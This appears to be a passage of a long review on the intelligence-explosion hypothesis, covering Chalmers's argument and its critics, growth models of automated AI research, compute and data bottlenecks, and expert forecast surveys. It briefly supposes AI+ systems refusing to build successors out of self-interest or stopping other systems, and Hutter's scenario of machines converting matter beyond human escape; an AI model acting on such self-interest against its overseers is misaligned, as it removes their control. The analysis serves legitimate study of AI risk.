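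Even so, Chalmers expects more trouble from defeaters than from the premises. Defeaters can occur at any of the three steps and include wars, shortages of energy or money, and decisions not to go ahead. He thinks decisions not to go ahead are the most likely. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, perhaps because they realised that doing so was not in their interest. A single system that valued creating successors could still set off the explosion if it came first, but if it came later, other AI+ systems might stop it.

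### Six objections and the replies

Walsh, who expects superhuman AI without runaway growth, gave six arguments against a singularity. Yampolskiy (2017) replied to each in *The Singularity May Be Near*, although he had made nearly the same six objections in 2015. The two computer scientists disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Neither rules out an intelligence explosion, but Walsh thinks it improbable, while Yampolskiy leans towards it.

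Walsh considers the "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest, and Yampolskiy says it is probably the strongest. The argument is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your ability to do it. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not made them any better at designing neural networks, which still took human effort. People also find it hard to improve their own intelligence, and IQ test scores rose only slowly over the last century.

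Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence would by definition surpass people in every field, including AI research. That may be so, but he assumes that the superintelligence already exists, and the question is whether a system about as capable as people could reach superintelligence. Walsh's example is out of date, since AI systems can now write computer programs, but his distinction still matters because writing a program well is not the same as discovering a better way to learn.

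Walsh's "diminishing returns" argument is that the easy improvements come first and later gains may shrink, as in the halving example above. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... This is true, but the series grows so slowly that it takes about 1.5 × 10^43 terms to reach 100. Even at one generation per second, a hundredfold gain would take far longer than the universe has existed. Yampolskiy adds that better machines might find better improvements, in which case returns would not diminish. That is possible, but it restates the proportionality thesis without giving a reason to believe it.

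Walsh's "anthropocentric" argument is that there is no particular reason for runaway growth to begin at the human level of intelligence. Some advocates reply that people are the only creatures able to design new intelligence. But this assumes what the advocates have to show, that people are clever enough to design the machine that starts the process. Yampolskiy defends the human level with the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person following rules with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. This defence is weak because a laptop with unlimited memory is also a universal computer, and nobody expects every laptop to start runaway growth.

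Two of the arguments concern limits. The first is that machines must obey the laws of physics, and Walsh suggests that intelligence may have its own limits too, much as people seem unable to maintain more than about 100 to 250 stable relationships. The second is that no program can solve some problems, and others need so many steps that even exponentially improving computers would fall behind. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be so far above us that growth would look like an explosion long before machines reached them, and that a superintelligence would not have to solve the impossible problems. Both replies are stronger than the arguments they answer. People cannot solve the impossible problems either, so a machine could be far ahead of us without solving them.

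The remaining argument, adapted from Vinge's speeded-up dog, is that speed alone does not bring intelligence. Yampolskiy thinks a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training, though he admits that this is speculation until someone simulates one. His more useful example is the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but can do it if sped up enough. Speed is therefore a kind of ability when a task has a deadline. Chalmers's argument does not depend on who is right, because he treats speed and intelligence separately.

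### Whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks what an intelligence explosion would be like for those inside it and those watching from outside. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world that runs on ever faster computers. If the minds and their world speed up together, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the real world, if they can see it, appears to slow down. If computing power grew hyperbolically, they could live through an endless future in a finite amount of our time without becoming any more intelligent.

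If the explosion stayed within a fixed amount of matter, people outside could at first record what happened and study it in slow motion. They would fall further behind until their equipment was too slow to record it at all. Perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so Hutter suspects that an advanced society might look like noise from outside. If the explosion instead turned more and more matter into computers, people outside would have to compete with the machines for resources or flee, and eventually they would be unable to escape.

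Hutter infers that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone recognising it as one, and wonders in what sense it would then have happened. The worry seems exaggerated, at least for the early stages. People could judge the machines without following their thoughts, by setting the same problems every year and counting how many the machines solved.

The more relevant case for Good's argument is a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It has more time to think about each observation, which should lead to better decisions, but it receives less new information for every hour of thought. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a chemist still has to wait for the same reaction to finish. The value of the extra thinking also depends on the program. Hutter notes that some programs produce better results the longer they run, while others level off and never reach the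 best answer.

Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses it does, because no player can improve on perfect play. He and his colleague Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is a score between zero and one that averages an agent's expected performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest score, but no computer can fully implement it.

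Intelligence cannot grow without limit on this scale, but that limit depends on the choice of scale. If intelligence I rises towards 1, then 1/(1 − I) rises towards infinity, and both formulas rank all systems in the same order. A rise in I from 0.99 to 0.999 is a gain of less than one per cent on the first scale and a tenfold gain on the second. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible for chess, but adds that even a tiny lead on it might decide which of several highly advanced competitors survived.

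### The demand for evidence

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. The hypothesis he attacks is a strong one, that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He gives five reasons for doubting that growth:

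- extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence
- good ideas become harder to find
- a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process
- resources and the laws of physics limit growth
- performance rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it

Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean improbable before anyone has looked at the evidence. History gives some reason to think faster growth is not so improbable. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since industrialisation. By these estimates, growth has twice jumped to a much faster rate and then settled there for a long time, which makes another jump more believable than continual acceleration.

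The evidence for proportionality itself is thin. Chalmers's main example is that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. And it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, so the example does not show one gain in design ability leading to the next.

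Thorstad is just as critical of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats the speed of progress as design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Bostrom supposes that capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, as Moore's law and better software might suggest. If so, improvement would get easier as systems become more capable, and growth would be hyperbolic. But chipmakers had to increase their effort enormously to keep Moore's law going.

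Bostrom also suggests that an AI could improve quickly by absorbing the contents of a great library. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that the benefits have been limited. This reply is less convincing, since no single person has read the whole library.

Thorstad's point about performance depends heavily on the choice of scale. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and several other tasks. But the chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise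 in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and neither is obviously the right measure of intelligence.

*Rebooting the Singularity* responds directly to such criticisms. It distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. It also defends strong growth, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur.

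The distinction matters because Thorstad is criticizing the claim of sustained growth over many orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. An explosion that fitted ten years of AI progress into one might need far fewer rounds of improvement, so his argument is weaker against it.

Thorstad also does not claim to have shown that rapid growth is impossible. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper of the same title, but calls them "undersupported" in the published version. The later wording is easier to defend, since a claim can lack support and still be true.

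### Intelligence as many abilities

So far, both sides have mostly treated intelligence as something a system can have more or less of. Logan and Braga (2020) reject this in their essay in *AI and the Singularity*, a collection by supporters and sceptics. They argue that human intelligence includes curiosity, imagination, emotion, values, wisdom and even humour, as well as logic and calculation. They say a computer has no sense of self and so no purposes of its own. In their view, human and machine intelligence are too different for either to be called greater.

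Logan and Braga also say that machine intelligence can never exceed human intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with their view that the two kinds can't be ranked. They admit that their list of abilities is subjective. Part of their purpose is to protect a humane idea of intelligence from people who might lower the standard until machines meet it.

Logan and Braga argue that machines will never fully replace people, citing how astronomers nearly missed the gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars. One detector registered the signal, but a glitch at another led the software there to reject it. A scientist who checked the data himself found it. This shows that the program was unreliable, but it doesn't show that every future program will be. Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018) complain in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, from the same collection, that many claims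 about what AI will never do rest on a human-centred use of the word "intelligence". They are equally critical of people who predict what AI will do by naively extrapolating past progress.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a related complaint in an article for IEET, a technology think tank. He had heard Chalmers present the argument and said that Chalmers consistently refused to define "AI", let alone AI+ and AI++. The published paper defines all three by comparison with people, but it does not define intelligence itself.

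Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires an ability, such as programming, for which getting better at it makes one at least proportionally better at creating systems that have it. If people can build systems that are better at it than they are, that ability will explode unless something prevents it. Other abilities will increase too only if they are correlated with it. He thinks such a correlation is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

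This answers much of the objection. A machine does not need a sense of humour to design a better machine, so an explosion in programming ability could happen even if intelligence is not a single thing. But the objection still applies to anyone who infers that a system better at designing AI will be better at everything. Programming skill may do little to improve a system's political judgement, for example, and each claim that one ability improves another needs its own evidence.

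### What measurement could settle

No experiment can show whether wisdom is part of intelligence, whether speed counts towards it, or whether I or 1/(1 − I) is the correct scale. Advocates can avoid most of these objections to the concept of intelligence by making a claim about a particular ability instead. Defeaters pose a different difficulty, since many of them depend on what governments, companies and perhaps machines decide to do.

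The arguments about meta-intelligence, diminishing returns and bottlenecks depend on quantities that researchers can measure, at least roughly. For a fixed set of tasks, they can record how much research it takes to halve the computing needed, and then how much it takes to halve it again. They can also measure how much of that research AI systems do and how much faster the work goes with their help. Progress speeds up if better systems add research capacity faster than further improvements become harder to find. However intelligent the machines are, it slows down if they add capacity more slowly than that.

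## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new ideas. Several groups have recently applied it to AI, because it puts growing research capacity and the growing difficulty of research into one equation. Most of the argument is about one number, r, and what the equation leaves out.

### The growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that the same computers do twice as much AI work when A doubles. Let L be the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, efficiency improves at the speed

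dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a lower value, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a percentage growth rate of L^λ · A^(−β), so if β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, percentage growth slows as A rises.

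If AI systems do all of the research using a fixed stock of computers, doubling A lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, or the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles.

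Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.35 times | the same | 0.79 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | about 7 years | 6 months | about 3 weeks |
| Time for ten doublings | about 27 years | 5 years | about 26 months |
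| Long-run behaviour | slower and slower growth | exponential growth | infinite after about 29 months |

At r = 0.7, progress slows but never stops, and efficiency still rises a thousandfold within a human lifetime. At r = 1.5, the model must break down before month 29.

An explosion can happen even as ideas get harder to find. At r = 1.5, β is about 0.67, and each doubling of efficiency would take a human team of constant size 59 per cent longer than the last. With AI researchers, progress still accelerates because the workforce doubles every time efficiency does, which more than makes up for the added difficulty.

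### Estimating r from the past

Researchers can estimate r using data from the years when humans did the research. As long as efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if research effort doubles every three years and efficiency doubles every two, r is 1.5.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that older industries such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed substantially more research to keep improving at the same rate. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but it does not settle whether r is above 1 for AI.

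Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, which would put r above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r separately for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent ranges are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes values below 1.

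Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. This count would miss people in neighbouring fields whose work helped if the field was defined too narrowly, and include people who contributed nothing if it was defined too widely.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons why such estimates could be wrong. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Computing power grew alongside software, so some gains credited to software may have depended on bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of computers, r would therefore be lower than the past suggests.

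Other omissions could make the true r higher. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after an AI model's initial training. They also treat better researchers as if they were more researchers, although a huge team of mediocre ones may be unable to replace a genius. Economists have mostly tested these economic models on growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows how well they work at the rates of an intelligence explosion.

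### A tenfold pace after 17 months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI does all AI research. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r, the ratio of λ to β, is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long.

For the pace to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Each doubling is shorter than the last, so nine take about 17 months in total. At that point, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

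The pace reaches tenfold only at the end of the 17 months. The nine doublings in that period would take about 40 months at today's pace. After that, the formula predicts much faster progress, but it also becomes less believable because it reaches infinity less than two months later.

The result requires r to stay at its past level, no other bottleneck to appear, and the research workforce to grow in proportion to A. The last condition is straightforward if A measures how cheaply a developer can run its systems, because the developer can run more of them when each costs less. But the 4.5 months refer to the cost of training, where gains produce better systems, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption that better systems are equivalent to proportionally more researchers "potentially questionable".

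The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while economists usually expect at most twice as fast. With the same r and λ = 1, the tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in the workforce when automation is complete. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computers to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write). A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do the daily work of about 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This applies only if AI systems as good as expert researchers cost no more to run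 than today's systems.

Holding hardware constant also removes a source of AI progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress has come from using more computing power. If so, software would have to improve twice as fast to maintain the overall pace once computing power stopped growing.

### How strong the loop is today

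People still do part of the research, so the workforce does not yet grow in proportion to A. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the present loop could already produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities:

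- the percentage rise in efficiency from one per cent more research effort
- the rise in research effort from a more capable AI system
- the rise in capability from more efficient software

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

They set the return to research effort at 1 because efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so the effect of efficiency on capability is 6.5 in the units of their formula. For self-improvement to speed up, the effect of capability on research must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

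Nobody has measured this effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is itself very likely an overestimate.

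This is consistent with the tenfold calculation because the two papers describe different stages of automation. Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the research workforce. Today, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each point increases research effort by 9 per cent, so together they increase it by just under half. The increase should get closer to 100 per cent as AI takes over more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect is already growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

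The gap between the estimate of 9 per cent and the threshold of 15 per cent is also uncertain. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, it grows more than sixfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that lowers the threshold to about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. Their data suggest that self-sustaining acceleration is unlikely so far, but do not rule it out.

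### Computing for experiments

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes a lot of computing. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for the final training of its products. Millions of AIs doing this research would have to share the company's computers.

The effect depends on how well thinking can replace computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is well above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is near zero, the inputs work like the two wheels of a bicycle, and extra front wheels are useless without more back wheels. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate σ from company data.

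Whitfill and Wu get opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so a shortage of computers need not stop an explosion. Their alternative model accounts for experiments growing with the largest AI systems. In that model, computing and labour can barely substitute for each other (σ is close to zero), so extra researchers achieve little without more computers. The data on research computing and wages are poor, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

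The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether useful experiments have to be large. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a huge training run. But researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and AIs doing research might learn to do it better. More efficient algorithms alone do not resolve this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. If developers respond by training still larger systems, the experiments have to grow too.

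Even fairly weak dependence on computing would limit the speed-up. Tom Davidson of Forethought illustrates this in a post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using a standard formula in which a parameter ρ (rho) sets how far labour and computing can replace each other. At ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If labour and computing have equal weight at the start, the limit is 2^(−1/ρ), which gives 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 2 at ρ = −1.

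A reader objected that the ratio of labour to computing has already varied by orders of magnitude, so if the formula were right, one of them should have become a severe bottleneck by now, and neither has. Davidson found this compelling and moved towards a higher ρ, which would raise the limit. He thought the objection was weaker if the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models, since a lab can run only a few of those. Even a 30-fold limit would allow an intelligence explosion in which years of advances happen within months.

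Computing power for training could also be a bottleneck. In the appendix to their paper, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if the computer is large enough to use it. In that case, capability on a fixed computer stops rising however good the algorithms become. The transformer shows that algorithms can depend on scale. But researchers may have found so many algorithms that work best on large computers because the computers kept growing. With fixed hardware, they might look for different ones.

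### Data

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People can write extra examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate tasks that the AI already does better than they do.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the model learns from the result, so it can generate its own training data. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI system can change a training program and measure whether the new version learns faster. It suits biology less, because checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

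Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. One source cited by Cunningham and colleagues argues that most of it did, while another argues that most improvements in algorithms let models get more from the data they had. If better data was the main cause, the kind of data matters, because filtering out poor internet text seems to bring a one-time gain, while developers can keep creating new practice problems. AI systems could help them create more.

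### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI does 90 per cent of research work instantly, but people have to do the rest at their usual speed. Research then becomes ten times as fast, and running more AI systems can't speed it up further. If people have to do only one per cent, research can become at most a hundred times as fast.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model. Better software can produce more AI research from the same computers, and it can reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. A company that makes only the first gain ends up with enormous numbers of AI researchers waiting for the same few people to do the remaining tasks. The growth model in terms of r leaves out this distinction because it assumes that people are no longer needed.

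AI may also improve some parts of a system much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two necessary processes that each use half of its computing power. If AI reduces one process's use to almost nothing, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. They expect such uneven improvement to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the neglected part uses most of the computing power. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

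The spurts are likely to come where a program can check the result quickly, such as when engineers try to make an existing model run faster. Judging a new model design takes longer and costs more. An AI system might therefore become superhuman at optimising software without getting much better at other work, and Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narrow acceleration could still lead to broad acceleration if the system found, for example, a much better way of learning from few examples.

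Nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain difficult for AI, or on how much they would hold back the rest.

### Training runs and the length of the loop

A large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not make the computers finish sooner. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. More efficient training would also shorten the wait, though developers may prefer to use the gain to train a more capable model.

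Some research steps also have to happen one after another, because the result of one determines what to try next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why this is a problem for forecasts based on r, which usually infer from historical growth what a much larger research workforce would achieve. If a problem takes 20 steps and each depends on the last, a million researchers may not solve it much faster than a thousand.

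*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how such delays affect the mathematics. In the standard equation, every improvement, however small, immediately helps to produce the next, but real improvements arrive in steps. Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the "generation time". He proves that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in before that date. If every round takes at least a second, growth stays finite at any date, however large the improvement in each round.

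In the r = 1.5 example, if the starting growth rate is the same but improvements feed back into research only once every three months, efficiency rises about 80-fold by month 30, when the original model has already reached infinity, and more than 500-fold by month 36. Efficiency grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. Ord thinks this kind of growth is much more plausible than growth to infinity.

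Ord suggests that an explosion might go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over and the self-improvement loop gets shorter, the growth rate climbs. When the loop cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a new and much faster exponential, then levels off as the systems approach some limit. That limit might come from physics, or much earlier from a shortage of data or the systems' general design. Ord does not think this makes self-improvement safe, since even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into each year.

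Ord also doubts that anyone could tell that growth is heading to infinity by measuring it for a while. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the month after may look hyperbolic, but if the rate keeps rising by 10 points a month, growth never reaches infinity. A loop strong enough to sustain acceleration now may weaken later, and a weak one may strengthen. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is therefore useful evidence about the present, but it cannot show how far an acceleration would go.

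In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about delays with a different model. He borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and uses it to compare how much an improvement raises later research productivity with how quickly research gets harder. When the number is above 1, a small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however fast the researchers work.

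More staff and computers can speed up progress without changing this number, so rapid progress doesn't prove that AI is amplifying its own improvement. Amplification can also begin too slowly for anyone to notice. Burtsev finds that, because companies learn from each other, the industry as a whole can have a number above 1 even if every company's own number is below 1.

### When hardware and the economy join in

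Most of these calculations hold the stock of computers constant, but better AI earns money, and companies spend some of it on more chips. AI could also help design better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. So even if the software loop is too weak to sustain acceleration alone, it could be strong enough in combination with the others.

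According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the economic condition is that every dollar the economy spends on running AI has to return more than a dollar of output. In today's economy, investing in more machines brings diminishing returns, because people still have to operate them. If AI can replace some of that labour, the returns may stop diminishing.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches infinity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This answers the objection about the last ten per cent of the work, since that limit rises as the human share shrinks. But the result then depends on how fast the human share shrinks, and the lack of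 data on tasks that are hard to automate is just as much of a problem here.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are judgements by people who study the question, not measurements. The order makes sense because producing more of the same chips requires no new ideas, so it is less affected as ideas become harder to find.

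The agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a small group wrote many of them. Davidson worked on several of Forethought's pieces and is one of Chan's co-authors. Whitfill co-wrote the estimates of r, the paper on computing bottlenecks and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. They have been open about the weaknesses of their data, but a mistaken assumption they share could affect all the results.

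Ord's point about generation time also matters more for hardware than for software. He notes that a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades to develop, while better training methods take months. Factories are also slow to build, so six years would leave time for only a few rounds of improvement through the hardware loop. An equation in which every gain feeds back immediately therefore probably puts the explosion too early.

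## How experts put a date on it, and why the dates differ

Growth models of self-improvement begin when AI takes over all AI research, but they don't predict when that will happen. To get a date, people ask experts, extend a measured trend, or collect predictions from forecasters who compete on a public website. Almost all of these forecasts are about events that might come shortly before the singularity, such as machines outperforming people at every task or an AI company no longer needing its human researchers. People would never agree on whether the singularity itself had happened. The newest median forecasts for these events range from 2027 to 2098, and much of that spread comes from differences between the events.

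### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. Respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were told to consider only whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047.

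The 2047 figure comes from an average of the researchers' forecasts, not from the middle researcher's answer. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50 per cent. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. If two researchers see a 60 per cent chance by 2040 and a third sees none, the average is 40 per cent, even though most of them think it more likely than not by that date.

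AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, about 10 per cent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 people's answers. The expected date for machines doing every task was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 while eight years passed. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers were also 21 months old when published, a long time in this field.

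### How the wording moves the answer

Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer about tasks. The gap had already appeared in the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation of labour 122 years away. In the fourth round it was still 56 years, with a date of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

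This is odd, because a job consists largely of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, there seems to be little left of the job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they suggest some possible ones. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. Despite the instructions, some people may also have estimated when firms would actually replace workers.

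A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which there would be a 50 per cent chance of machines that do every task, while the other half estimated the chance for fixed years. The date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. The published 2047 is a compromise between the resulting dates of 2040 and 2057, and nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

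The forecast date also depends on how much AI must be able to do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences, for *Forecasting Transformative AI*, about the tasks that humans are currently paid to do. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to do 90 per cent of these tasks in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50.

Results also depend on who answers. In the same study, people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the two general conferences. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the rest. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013 had a median of 2040, but *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the survey's 170 respondents came from a conference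 on AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

### A panel and its conditional median

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, which makes changes of mind easier to see. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 round. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human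 labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median date was 2047.

The 2050 date is a conditional median, because it covers only futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. The experts put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of that, or 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, which a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065 puts at about 2057. This correction is rough, since it combines medians from two questions and may not match any one expert's view. But it shows that quoting "AGI by 2050" from this survey overstates the experts'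 confidence.

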